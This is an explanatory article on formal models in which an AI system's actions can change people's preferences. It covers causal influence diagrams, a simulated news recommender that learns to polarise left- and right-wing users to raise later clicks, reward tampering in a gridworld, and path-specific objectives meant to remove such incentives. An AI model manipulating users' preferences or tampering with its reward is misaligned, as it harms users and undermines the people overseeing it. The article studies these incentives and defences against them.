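# Formal models that treat human preferences as changeable state

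## What it means to treat a preference as state

Formal models of decision-making specify what an agent can do, how the world responds and how good the results are. In artificial intelligence (AI), the measure of how good the results are usually represents what some person wants, and it stays the same throughout the model. A smaller family of models instead treats a person's preferences as part of the state of the world and lets an AI system's actions change them, much as a month of recommended videos can change what a viewer likes to watch.

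Treating preferences as state raises two questions. The first is when a reward-maximising system gains by changing what people want, and what its designers can do about it. The second is whether measures of an agent's power capture its control over what someone else wants. Researchers have measured power by how many outcomes or goals an agent can reach (POWER is one example), and a count of this kind may not capture that control. Both questions require the same few formal tools.

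### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process, or MDP, models step-by-step choice. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each state. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that is relevant to what happens next.

MIT's *Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a chapter of course notes, uses an unreliable old machine as its example. The object inside is dirty, clean, painted or ejected, and the machine has buttons to wash, paint and eject it. Washing leaves the object clean with probability 0.9 and dirty otherwise. Painting a clean object works with probability 0.8, misses with probability 0.1, and with probability 0.1 the machine dumps rusty dust on the object and makes it dirty. Painting a dirty object has no effect.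 Ejecting the object ends the game, with a reward of 10 if it is painted and 0 otherwise. Every other button press gives a reward of -3.

A policy is a rule that names an action for each state. The obvious policy here is to wash what is dirty, paint what is clean and eject what is painted. The value of a policy π in a state s is the total reward it will collect from there on average, with each step of delay shrinking later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Value therefore obeys the Bellman equation:

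V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′)

Here R is the reward function, T is the transition function, and the sum runs over possible next states s′. The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. The MIT notes give two reasons to discount: people would rather have money now than next week, and the process might stop at any step with probability 1 − γ.

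When γ is 0.9, the obvious policy is worth 10 from "painted", about 4.7 from "clean" and about 0.9 from "dirty", so washing a dirty object is slightly better than throwing it out, which is worth 0. When γ is 0.8, the washing route from "dirty" is worth about −0.4, so the best policy ejects dirty objects at once. The same trade-off applies to any system for which changing somebody's mind reduces reward now and increases it later.

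The rewards of 10, 0 and −3 in this model represent the owner's preference for painted objects. If the 10 went to clean objects instead, the machine would work exactly as before, but the best policy would be different. No button changes those numbers. The machine's camera can detect that an object is dirty, but the model has no variable for the owner no longer wanting paint. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes standard reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by reward, as encoding preferences in a fixed reward function outside the state of the system.

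### Three places for a changeable preference

Suppose the owner can go off paint after all. A modeller has to put that fact somewhere.

The mildest option is to treat the preference as a hidden cause of behaviour and leave the reward function unchanged. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) model news recommendation as an MDP in which the state records recent clicks, an action is an item to show, and reward comes from engagement. They imagine two students who have just joined a platform. Both have seen the same three articles on student politics and clicked on all of them, one out of interest in politics and the other because friends appear in the cover photos. Their recorded states are identical, but if both are now shown an article on federal politics, the student who is interested in politics is more likely to click. Since something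 outside the record helps determine the next state, Kasirzadeh and Evans add it as a variable θ, which affects the next state and can itself be affected by the latest recommendation. The reward function does not include θ, so a click earns the same reward whatever the motive, and preferences affect reward only through behaviour.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) gives a more explicit version. It represents a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers uₜ and an item of content as a list xₜ of the same length. The item's value to the user is the sum of the products of matching entries. If the two entries stand for politics and sport, a user at (0.9, 0.2) gets 0.9 from a purely political item and 0.2 from a purely sporting one. The preferences are part of a larger internal state, which changes after each choice in a way that depends on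 the items shown. Nobody observes uₜ directly, but the user's choices are evidence about it because the model assumes a known rule linking preferences to choices. In this model, uₜ influences what the user clicks and also determines how much the content is worth to them.

That second role is the main one when θ is a parameter of the reward function. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single reward function with a family of them, one for each value of θ, and calls the result a Dynamic Reward MDP. The same event can then earn different rewards depending on which θ is used to evaluate it. In the paper's opening example, Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. The reward for the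 meal depends on whether it is evaluated with her earlier θ or her later one.

A preference can also be the standard for judging a whole history. If ξ is the full record of states, actions and values of θ, then U(ξ) is a single number that rates it. U might score every meal by what Alice wanted at the start, what she wants at the end, or a blend of the two. Kanwal and Tran use the final preference in a constraint they call reflective endorsement. A policy is admissible only if the person's dissatisfaction with the whole trajectory, judged from their final preference state, is within a set tolerance.

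A model can use all of these at once, with θ affecting what Alice orders, how she rates it and how she later sees the year. How much θ should contain is less settled. Carroll and colleagues include anything internal that affects a person's evaluations, such as beliefs and moods, partly because methods that learn reward functions from human feedback don't separate these anyway. Such a method treats someone who clicks on clickbait as someone who prefers it. Carroll and colleagues concede that it sounds odd to say a person has a new reward function when they stop wanting breakfast after eating it.

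Kanwal and Tran give beliefs a separate variable and divide θ into layers, from momentary urges through practical goals and identity to abstract values. They also separate the AI's action from the framing and presentation that its designers choose, since either can change a preference. These distinctions make the model tidier, but the system observes neither beliefs nor preferences and has to infer both from the same behaviour and language.

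### Whose evaluation counts

Treating a preference as state doesn't seem to require new mathematics. The state of an MDP can hold anything, so it can include the preference θ. The state becomes the pair (s, θ), one reward function takes both as inputs, and the result is an ordinary MDP. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version. For any function U(ξ) of the trajectory ξ, they construct an MDP whose state holds the entire history so far and whose reward is zero until the last step, when it is U(ξ). A policy is optimal in this new MDP exactly when it maximises expected U in the original. The state space may become enormous, but in principle the standard theory applies.

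The construction takes U as an input, however, so it leaves open the difficulty of choosing U. In another of their examples, Diana is tired on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100. A nudge energises her, and she then rates all nudges at +100, including those given when she is tired. Suppose the trainer nudges her three times in a row. If each nudge is given the rating she holds when it arrives, the total is −100 + 100 + 100, or 100. Using her tired ratings for all three gives −300, and using her energised ratings gives +300. Including θ in the state lets a computer track whether she is tired or energised at each step, but somebody still has to choose which of the three totals to use.

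When θ is part of an MDP's state, the natural reward scores each step by the θ of that moment. Carroll and colleagues point out that this is one choice among several, and that even the notation does not require it. Each transition has a θ before and a θ after, and the natural reading ignores the one after.

We can't settle the matter from the numbers either. Carroll and colleagues attach the same states, actions, transitions and rewards to a different story, in which a system shows a man conspiracy content until he welcomes it. Many people would side with energised Diana but against the new conspiracy theorist, yet any formula that uses only the model's structure must treat the two cases alike. One could object that the model must then have left out whatever makes them different. Carroll and colleagues accept this up to a point, but answer that eliciting all the relevant information from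 people, in the form of rewards, will be very hard in practice. The objection is logically sound, but anyone who makes it grants that the numbers given are not enough, because the missing information is a judgement about which influences are legitimate, and the dynamics of θ do not contain it.

Economists met the same problem decades earlier, because they measure welfare by people's preferences. Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, asks how anyone can evaluate an economic system with "a measuring rod that itself changes with the system". A first attempt at an answer, by von Weizsäcker (1971), in *Notes on endogenous change of tastes*, covered a world of two goods and showed that some welfare economics survives there. The later work extends this to any number of goods. A consumer's utility U(x; q) depends on the goods consumed, x, and on a taste state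 q that past consumption pushes around:

dq/dt = Qx − αq

The matrix Q sets how consumption feeds into tastes, and α sets how fast old influences fade. Utilities at different values of q are not comparable, so von Weizsäcker compares only neighbouring moments. He counts a step as an improvement if, by present tastes, the present basket of goods is at least as good as the ones just before it. But a person who tires of whatever is at hand could improve at every step and arrive back at the start. To avoid this circle, he assumes that tastes lean towards what a person already has. Under that assumption and some further conditions, the improvements add up to a consistent ranking. The ranking therefore depends on a law about how tastes change. Whether tastes would still obey that law if a machine were rewarded for changing them is a separate question.

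Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, instead proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explaining changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes. On their account, a man who wants more good music the more he hears has the same tastes as before, but has built up "consumption capital", a stock of skill that lets him get more appreciation from each hour of listening. Past euphoria from heroin reduces the corresponding stock, so the same euphoria then takes more of the drug, and use can rise while euphoria falls. Stigler and Becker said that their hypothesis could not be proved directly and should be judged by how well it explained behaviour.

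In MDP terms, music capital is a state variable, and past behaviour changes it just as past behaviour changes q. The disagreement is over whether the variable that changes is also the standard for evaluating outcomes. With a fixed utility function, it is always clear whose evaluation counts, and Stigler and Becker conclude that a person who uses heroin while accurately foreseeing the harm is better off than if somebody had prevented it. Anyone who thinks that heroin changes what its users want would need a further argument to accept that conclusion.

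### Reading a causal influence diagram

A diagram can often show whether a system has anything to gain by changing θ, which is a separate question from whose evaluation should count. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams (CIDs), graphs whose arrows show what causes what and never form a loop. A CID has three types of node. A decision node, conventionally drawn as a square, is a choice the agent makes. A structure node, a circle, is some other variable in the world, such as a user's opinion. A utility node, a diamond, is a quantity the agent maximises, and no arrow leaves it.

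The diagrams in Kasirzadeh and Evans use two styles of arrow. A solid arrow into a circle or a diamond means that the variable at its head depends on the variable at its tail. A dashed arrow into a square means that the agent knows the value of the variable at its tail when it decides.

In the diagram for a recommender that chooses posts and earns reward for clicks, a solid arrow runs directly from the square for posts to the diamond for clicks, because some posts attract more clicks than others. A longer route runs from posts to the user's opinion and from the opinion to clicks. Every circle on a path that follows the arrows from the square to a diamond, such as the user's opinion here, is a variable that the agent could gain by influencing. Everitt and colleagues call this property an instrumental control incentive.

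Both halves of the route matter, from the decision to the opinion and from the opinion to clicks. The opinion that the user held before seeing any posts affects clicks, but no arrow leads from the decision to that opinion, so the agent cannot control it. The posts might also sway a neighbour who hears about them but never uses the platform. No arrow leads from the neighbour's opinion to clicks, so changing it is a side effect that earns the agent no reward.

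A Markov decision process (MDP) can be drawn as a causal influence diagram (CID) by giving each variable a separate node at each time step. If the diagram includes θ, the person's interests, a path runs from a recommendation to θ at the next step, then to the following state and a later reward. If the modeller omits θ, the diagram no longer shows this path, even though real users are just as open to influence. The quality of the analysis therefore depends on which variables the modeller includes.

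Everitt and colleagues name other limits. Their criterion shows only that an incentive is possible for some set of numbers that fits the diagram. It cannot compare the strengths of two incentives, and it requires the modeller to know the causal relationships beforehand. Diagrams of this kind also do not work well when those relationships change over time.

The path from posts through opinions to clicks illustrates a warning that the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave in the 2019 book *Human Compatible* and repeated in the essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. A system that maximises clicks over the long run can learn to make people more predictable in what they click on, as well as fitting its suggestions to their tastes. More predictable people are easier to serve, and Russell suggests that this may be adding to polarization in many countries. The argument shows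 that such a policy could increase clicks, but not whether a real recommender would find one. Changing people is hard, and the extra clicks might be few compared with those the system gets by showing users what they already like.

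## User tampering: a recommender that can change what its users like

Kasirzadeh and Evans (posted online in 2021, published in 2023) ask whether a recommender would learn the kind of policy that Russell described. They define user tampering as a recommender changing its users' preferences because doing so raises its later reward. They use a causal influence diagram to locate the incentive for tampering, then train a simple recommender on simulated users to test whether it learns to tamper.

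### The path through the user's interests

The simplest diagram of the news recommender leaves out preferences. At each step t, the record of clicks Sₜ and the recommended item Aₜ lead to a new record, Sₜ₊₁, and the reward Rₜ is 1 if the new record contains one more click. Every path from a recommendation to a reward, such as Aₜ → Sₜ₊₁ → Rₜ, therefore runs through records of clicks. The designers want the system to use these paths, since its job is to produce records with many clicks.

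The two students with identical records don't fit this diagram, which is why the new record needs the preference state θ as a further cause. Kasirzadeh and Evans let θ depend on any number of its own earlier values as well as on the latest recommendation. The arrow from the recommendation to θ creates a path to a later click:

Aₜ → θₜ₊₁ → Sₜ₊₂ → Rₜ₊₁

Longer versions pass through many values of θ before they reach a reward. Adding other measures of engagement, such as reading time, makes the diagram bigger but leaves these arrows in place.

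Each of these paths leads to a reward at least one step after the item that started it, so a recommender that optimises only for the click on the current item gains nothing from them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), which adapts the same diagram, therefore links the incentive to optimising the sum of rewards over time. *MONA* (2025) proves a general result of this kind for a training method that scores each action only by its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. The agent then has an incentive to control the state its action produces but no later states, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner has an incentive to control all of them.

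Companies train recommenders with rewards that include later engagement. According to *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), Pinterest tested such a system on 1.5% of its traffic for three to four weeks and found statistically significant gains in engagement. The test did not measure whether users' tastes changed.

### Learnable and exploited tampering

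Since θ lies on a path from a decision to a reward, the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on θ. Everitt and colleagues define this incentive with a thought experiment. Suppose that the best policy shows a user a political post. Keep the post as it is, but give the user the opinions they would have had after some other post, d. If the expected number of clicks changes, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. In symbols, the condition is

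E[U(θ_d)] ≠ E[U]

for every optimal policy, given what the agent observes when it decides. U is the total reward, and U(θ_d) is the total reward when θ takes the value it would have had after d while the agent's actual choice has its usual effect along every other path.

The theorem that connects this definition to paths in a diagram covers a single decision, but a recommender makes many. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) handle this by assuming a policy for all later steps, which leaves only the current decision to be made.

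The condition requires only that the two expected rewards differ, so it doesn't identify which changes to θ would increase the agent's expected reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore say that an agent has an instrumental goal to influence θ in a particular way if it has an instrumental control incentive on θ and influencing θ in that way increases its expected reward. They call user tampering "learnable" for a recommender that has such a goal for θ at any time step.

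A recommender may still never learn to tamper, so they define "exploited" tampering separately. Their definition compares the policy π that the recommender learned with the policy π′ that the same learning process would produce if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. The recommender exploits user tampering if π and π′ choose different items in at least one state.

This second definition is useful because it compares behaviour without referring to the system's intentions. It is also very broad. Suppose sensational headlines attract clicks today but put people off the news in the long run. A recommender that learned to avoid them for this reason would behave differently from π′, and so would count as exploiting user tampering, although few users would complain. A difference in one rarely visited state would count too. The definition detects that the effect on preferences changed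 the policy, but not how much it changed or whether the user is worse off.

### Why remedies for reward tampering mostly fail

Users decide whether a recommended item succeeds, so they could be seen as the recommender's reward function. Changing them would then be reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates reward tampering with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the agent's reward function starts out rewarding rocks by mistake. The agent can visit the user, who corrects the error, or step on tiles that switch the reward for each object between −1 and +1. An ordinary agent gets the most reward by setting both rewards to +1 and collecting everything.

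Everitt, Hutter and colleagues suggest that social media algorithms may already be tampering with their rewards, if they influence users' emotions to generate more likes. Kasirzadeh and Evans classify this behaviour differently. In their model, the reward function is a fixed rule that gives the recommender one point per click. Recommendations change the probability of a click, which is part of the transition function, so Kasirzadeh and Evans describe user tampering as "transition tampering".

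The grid also has a fixed standard. The user wants diamonds whatever the agent does to the tiles, so an altered reward function does not match what the user wants. The recommender has no such standard, because the system changes θ, which is also what it ought to serve.

The classification depends partly on how one describes the system. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues note that what counts as reward-function tampering depends on which part of the environment one interprets as the reward function. But the remedies depend on which arrows are in the diagram, and the two problems have different arrows whatever one calls them.

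Three of the remedies for reward tampering work as follows:

- A time-inconsistency-considering agent judges future outcomes by its current reward function, while taking into account that its later self may use a different one.
- A direct-learning agent treats the intended reward function as a fixed unknown and uses the user's feedback as evidence about it.
- A counterfactual agent uses the reward function it would have ended up with if it had followed a designated safe policy.

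Kasirzadeh and Evans reject all three for recommenders because each assumes that the hidden parameters carry no information about the next state. In the recommender's diagram, that would mean deleting the arrow from θ to the record of clicks. Clicks would then be unrelated to interests, and the system could not learn what users like.

A time-inconsistency-ignoring agent, which plans as if its current reward function will stay in force, does not need this assumption. Everitt and colleagues had proposed an equivalent design for content recommendation, which models what the user likes now and rewards the system for the clicks that the model predicts. The system then gains nothing by changing the user's opinions, because the model still predicts clicks from the original ones.

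Kasirzadeh and Evans see two difficulties with it. Somebody has to build a sufficiently detailed model of each user's tastes, and that model goes out of date. If a user becomes interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the platform, a system tied to the old model will keep showing too little politics. Updating the model requires a way to tell natural changes from induced ones, and so does penalizing preference shifts.

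*Discovering Agents* (2022) presents a method for working out from experiments which parts of a system behave as agents. It applies the method to this design and raises a more basic problem. In practice, a company would probably train the model of the user on past clicks, which already reflect how people reacted to earlier recommendations. If people reacted differently, the model would predict different clicks and the recommender would learn a different policy, so the recommender would still be adapting to how people can be influenced. Everitt and colleagues had warned against including such effects in the model, and suggested training it to predict clicks on each post as if the post were offered on its own. But the diagram looks the same whichever way the model is trained, although the version they suggested is safe in the intended sense and the one trained on past clicks may not be.

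On these grounds, *Discovering Agents* questions all incentive analysis by diagram, including the work on user tampering. It says a diagram can be trusted on the condition that the rules generating the non-decision variables do not depend on one another. This objection weakens a claim that a design is safe more than it weakens the warning about user tampering, because the path through θ is visible in the recommender's click record and the reward comes from actual clicks.

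Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest splitting the recommender into several models, one for each group with a stake in its output. Models for content creators or for society could plan ahead with reinforcement learning, while the model for users would not. This removes the long-term reward for users' clicks, but creators also do better when users come to like their work. A model that plans ahead for creators could therefore still be rewarded for changing what users like.

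### The simulation

In the simulation, the recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each of them a political article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The preference state θ consists of the user's probabilities of clicking on an article from each source. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender on five users with these starting values:

| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
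|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Articles from the other side polarise left-wing and right-wing users. When a left-wing user receives a right-wing article, the simulation multiplies the user's probability of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that is greater than 1 on average. Left-wing articles have the same effect on a right-wing user's probability of clicking on right-wing articles. The centrist does not react. The simulation caps click probabilities at 0.75, because Kasirzadeh and Evans thought it unrealistic for a user to click on everything from one side.

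The recommender observes six counts rather than θ: how many articles it has shown from each source and how many of those the user has clicked. With at most 30 recommendations, these counts have just under two million possible combinations, which is few enough for tabular Q-learning. This algorithm keeps a table of estimates of the future reward from each action in each state, and updates them with experience.

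Commercial systems usually replace the table with a neural network. Kasirzadeh and Evans kept the table because tabular Q-learning provably converges on the best policy, whereas a neural network might learn a harmless policy only because it failed to find a better one. But this guarantee requires the state to contain everything relevant to what happens next, and the six counts leave out θ, so the guarantee is weaker here than it sounds.

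Kasirzadeh and Evans ran the trained policy for 10,000 episodes with each user. For left-wing users, it mostly recommends centrist and left-wing articles in the first quarter of an episode, which helps to identify the user. In the second quarter it mostly recommends right-wing articles, even though these users seldom click on them. In the second half it mostly recommends left-wing articles, which the users are now more likely to click. For right-wing users, the policy follows the same pattern with left and right swapped. It does not polarise the centrist user, and its recommendations closely follow that user's initial tastes.

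The same three phases appeared with users the recommender had not been trained on. These included an "extremely left" user, who began with a 0.5 probability of clicking on left-wing articles and 0.05 for the others, and users on both the left and the right who disliked centrist articles.

The second phase is good evidence of exploited tampering. If articles could not change preferences, showing the strong-left user a right-wing article would mean a 0.1 chance of a click instead of 0.4, and the only later benefit would be information about the user. The recommender has already collected most of that information by the second quarter, so π′ would gain little by continuing to show right-wing articles.

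### How strong the incentive was

The result depends on how much each right-wing article raises the strong-left user's probability of clicking on left-wing articles. Suppose the recommender knows from the start that it has this user. If it shows only left-wing articles and the user never changes, it can expect 30 × 0.4, or 12, clicks. If it first shows eight right-wing articles, it can expect 0.8 clicks from those, so the remaining 22 articles must earn at least 11.2 to match that total. That requires a click probability of about 0.51, so each right-wing article has to raise the probability by only about 3%. If the eight articles raise it to the 0.75 cap, the expected total is 17.3 clicks.

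In an episode of only 12 recommendations, the recommender could never recover the clicks it loses by showing the same eight right-wing articles, because the user would have to click each of the last four articles with probability 1. A recommender that plans over many interactions with a user can therefore have a strong incentive to polarise, while one that plans over a single short visit has less time to recover the lost clicks.

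Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared their policy with a crude baseline that recommends at random for the first ten articles and then sticks to whichever source has the best average so far. The baseline earned a similar total reward. They see this as further cause for concern because repeated training runs converged on the tampering policy even though a less harmful one did about as well.

The same result suggests that the advantage of tampering was small in this environment, and that a designer could have ruled it out while losing few clicks. But the result doesn't measure that advantage cleanly, because the baseline also polarises its users somewhat and then benefits from it. About a third of its ten random articles come from the side that a left-wing or right-wing user opposes. A better comparison would train the recommender with the polarisation effect switched off, which produces π′, and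 then count that policy's clicks with the effect switched on.

A small advantage could still matter commercially. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live tests of YouTube's reinforcement-learning recommender in which successive improvements changed watch time by less than one percent, and each improved version became the standard for testing the next. Those gains need not have come from changing what viewers like, but a company that keeps improvements this small might also keep one that works that way.

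The incentive in the simulation depends on the assumption that opposing articles polarise users, and the evidence for that effect is mixed. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* cites an experiment in which exposure to opposing views on Twitter increased polarisation. It also cites a two-month experiment on Facebook in which news from the other side reduced affective polarisation, meaning hostility between political camps. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* found few "boomerang effects", in which opposing news strengthens people's existing views. The incentive also depends on polarised users clicking more often, so a change in attitude alone would not be enough.

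If the factor were 1, opposing articles would have no effect and the recommender would gain nothing by tampering. If it were below 1, opposing articles would make users less interested in their own side's articles, and the recommender would gain by withholding those opposing articles. The causal influence diagram has the same arrows whether the factor is above or below 1. A diagram can rule out an instrumental goal, as Everitt, Hutter and colleagues point out, but determining the direction and size of an incentive requires data about how people respond.

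A later simulation contains the same path but gives a different result. Sparr's master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), was inspired by Kasirzadeh and Evans. It places users on a scale from −1 (far left) to 1 (far right) and uses seven categories of political content. Content close to a user's beliefs attracts them, opposing content repels them, and dissatisfied users can leave. Sparr trained recommenders with a neural-network version of Q-learning and tested each on 1,000 simulated users.

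Sparr trained one recommender with equal reward for all clicks. It changed users' beliefs only a little on average and generally avoided extreme content. The distance between left-wing and right-wing users grew, but fewer users held extreme views. The recommender's click rate was 60%, compared with 61% for a simple rule that tried the categories and then kept to the most successful one. Sparr also trained a recommender that earned reward only for clicks on far-left and far-right content. It pushed users towards both extremes, and its click rate was 59%.

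Polarising users was therefore possible in Sparr's simulation, but it did not bring in more clicks, probably because the two simulations connect beliefs to clicks differently. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, polarisation directly raises the probability that a user will click on articles from their own side. In Sparr's, that probability depends on how open-minded the user is and how close the content is to the user's beliefs, so an extreme user is no more likely to click on extreme content than a moderate is to click on moderate content. Moving a user to an extreme therefore loses clicks during the shift and does not lead to more clicks afterwards.

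## Path-specific objectives: removing the reason to change preferences

Farquhar and colleagues cut the links that lead into a user's interests. Their agent still responds to preferences, but its training score leaves out any reward it gains by changing them. The remedies that Kasirzadeh and Evans rejected, by contrast, would have cut the link from the user's interests to the user's clicks.

### Delicate state

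Farquhar and colleagues divide the state of an MDP into a robust part, S, and a delicate part, Z. A part of the state is delicate if it is both subtle, meaning designers would find it hard to specify a reward for it, and manipulable, meaning deliberate action on it can easily cause harm. The paper's main example is a person's political beliefs. In a recommender, Z would be the preference state θ.

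They list five sources of subtlety. First, there may be no defensible ranking of the possible values, or it may be unethical to write one down, as with political views. Second, a ranking may exist, but nobody trusts the designers to describe it. Third, the reward may be unenforceable, because Z is the mechanism that issues rewards and an agent that alters Z can also remove the punishment for altering it. Fourth, the law may forbid the reward, as when Z is a market price that a trading system must not manipulate. Fifth, the designers may want a division of roles, like that of judges who apply the law and ignore the political consequences.

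Removing the incentive to control Z makes an agent safe only if Z is also stable, meaning actions not aimed at Z are unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right spots but stays shut when someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet.

### Scoring an action without one of its effects

The method relies on path-specific effects, which measure what an action does along only some causal routes. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, give the example of a lecturer who can put a lecture online, which affects test results both directly and through attendance. To isolate the effect through attendance, one asks how students would do if the lecture were not online but attendance were what it would have been with the lecture online.

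A path-specific objective for this lecturer could exclude attendance. It would score the online lecture by the test results that would follow if attendance stayed at its offline level. In general, an ordinary agent chooses the action a that maximises

E[U(a, Z_a)]

where U is the total reward and Z_a is the course that the delicate state takes after a. The path-specific agent maximises

E[U(a, Z_ā)]

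where ā is a default action. The delicate state now develops as it would have done after ā, whatever the agent does. Training takes five steps:

1. Draw the causal influence diagram and mark the delicate variables.
2. Assume a policy for all later decisions.
3. Forecast how Z would develop by default, without using the action under evaluation.
4. Simulate the total reward of each candidate action, with Z following the forecast and everything else responding to the action.
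5. Train the agent towards the action with the highest simulated reward.

The third step removes the arrows into Z from the agent's actions and from the robust state, since an action could otherwise affect Z through that state. The arrows out of Z remain. No path then runs from the decision through Z to the reward, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z in the altered model.

Designers can forecast Z by simulating a policy they trust, by applying a rule about how Z usually changes, or by holding Z at its present value. Farquhar and colleagues prefer simulating a trusted policy where a good enough simulator exists. Some simulation is unavoidable, because the objective refers to a world in which the agent shows a post but the user's opinions develop as if the agent had not shown it. For effects that take more than one time step, experiments alone cannot identify the reward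 in such a world, so designers also need assumptions about how the variables interact.

### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. A person is standing on the short route, beside a river. The person's position is the delicate state, and the agent has three actions:

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
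|---|---|---|
| Take the long route | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short route | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Shove the person | Reward 0, person falls in the river | Nothing happens |

An ordinary optimal agent shoves the person and takes the short route, for a total of 10. A penalty of 11 for shoving would reduce that total to −1, so the agent would take the long route instead, for a total of 1. Shoving clearly deserves a penalty here, but the path-specific agent is meant for cases in which nobody knows what penalty to set.

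That agent evaluates every plan as if the person will stay on the path. Shoving the person gains it nothing, because in the altered model the person still blocks the short route afterwards. The agent takes the long route and earns 1, even though it has no information about how bad it is to push someone into a river.

If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short route, because it now holds the person's position fixed at "river". Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that acts at random a tenth of the time. This agent sometimes shoves the person by accident and then takes advantage of it. Its average reward is 1.43, or 0.9 after subtracting the penalty of 11 for each shove.

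Farquhar and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage, and it does no further harm to a person who has already fallen in. It is more worrying when Z is a preference. A recommender that resets its forecast to the user's current tastes will go on to serve any new tastes it has caused by accident. A series of small accidental changes could add up to a large one, even though the recommender never had an incentive to cause any of them.

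### Hidden incentives in a simulated recommender

The recommender experiment uses a simulation from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. A recommender can cause it by changing who uses the platform or what a given user likes. The shift need not be bad, since a collision alarm that works well also changes its own inputs by preventing collisions.

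Krueger and colleagues distinguish having an incentive from acting on it. An incentive to cause such a shift is present if the shift would improve performance, and hidden if the learner would not learn to exploit it even with unlimited capacity and training. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even if the reward stays the same.

One of their tests for this is a repeated prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating costs half a point now and adds one point to the next round, so constant cooperation earns 0 per round and constant defection earns −½. A learner that optimises only its present reward should defect. If it cooperates, it is giving up present reward to improve its future inputs, which its designers did not intend.

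Simple learners passed the test, but many failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that cooperate get a better next round, so this selection can favour them even though each learner considers only the present round. A company that compares versions of a recommender over several weeks and keeps the best one may be selecting in a similar way.

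The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so the benefit of a learner's investment goes to a competitor. In most settings, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of the simple learners, but cooperation still reached as much as 20% with ten learners and selection at every step.

The simulated recommender has ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article always increases that type of user's interest in the topic, and users come back more often if they like what they see. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%. Context swapping did not help. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to the copies of the environment, which start out alike but become different,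 so they no longer show what would have happened without a given learner's influence.

In their experiment, Farquhar and colleagues marked users' interests, but not their loyalty, as delicate because they thought a platform may fairly win loyalty through good service. They applied the path-specific objective to the score used to decide which recommenders to copy. One version calculated this score with users' original interests, another with the interests a random recommender would have produced, and a third with interests updated by a rule that slightly strengthened each user's favourite topic at every step.

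Over 100 runs, all three versions reduced the change in interests by similar amounts, though the random-recommender version reduced it slightly more. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Users' interests still drifted, but they drifted somewhat even under a recommender that chose every article at random.

### No incentive is not the same as no effect

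The remaining drift illustrates the method's main limit. A path-specific agent is not rewarded for changing preferences, but it is not penalized for changing them either. Krueger and colleagues consider this often preferable to an incentive to preserve preferences, since good arguments and evidence also change people's minds. In *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues distinguish an agent that tries not to influence people, which penalties on influence produce, from one that does not try to influence them, which path-specific objectives produce.

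How much a path-specific objective protects users depends on how they react to content that the system chose for other reasons. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, only articles from the opposing side polarise users. A path-specific recommender that had identified the user as strong-left would not be rewarded for the later clicks that right-wing articles bring, so it would show left-wing articles throughout and leave the user's preferences unchanged. In Krueger and colleagues' simulation, showing people what they already like narrows their interests, so the same objective only slows the change.

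Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that several earlier proposals implicitly depend on stability. They argue that some delicate states probably are stable, since political preferences already withstand competing pressures from many directions and most people can think independently while others try to persuade them. They also accept that an example can show that a state is unstable but nothing similar can prove that it is stable, so stability is an empirical question and a matter of degree.

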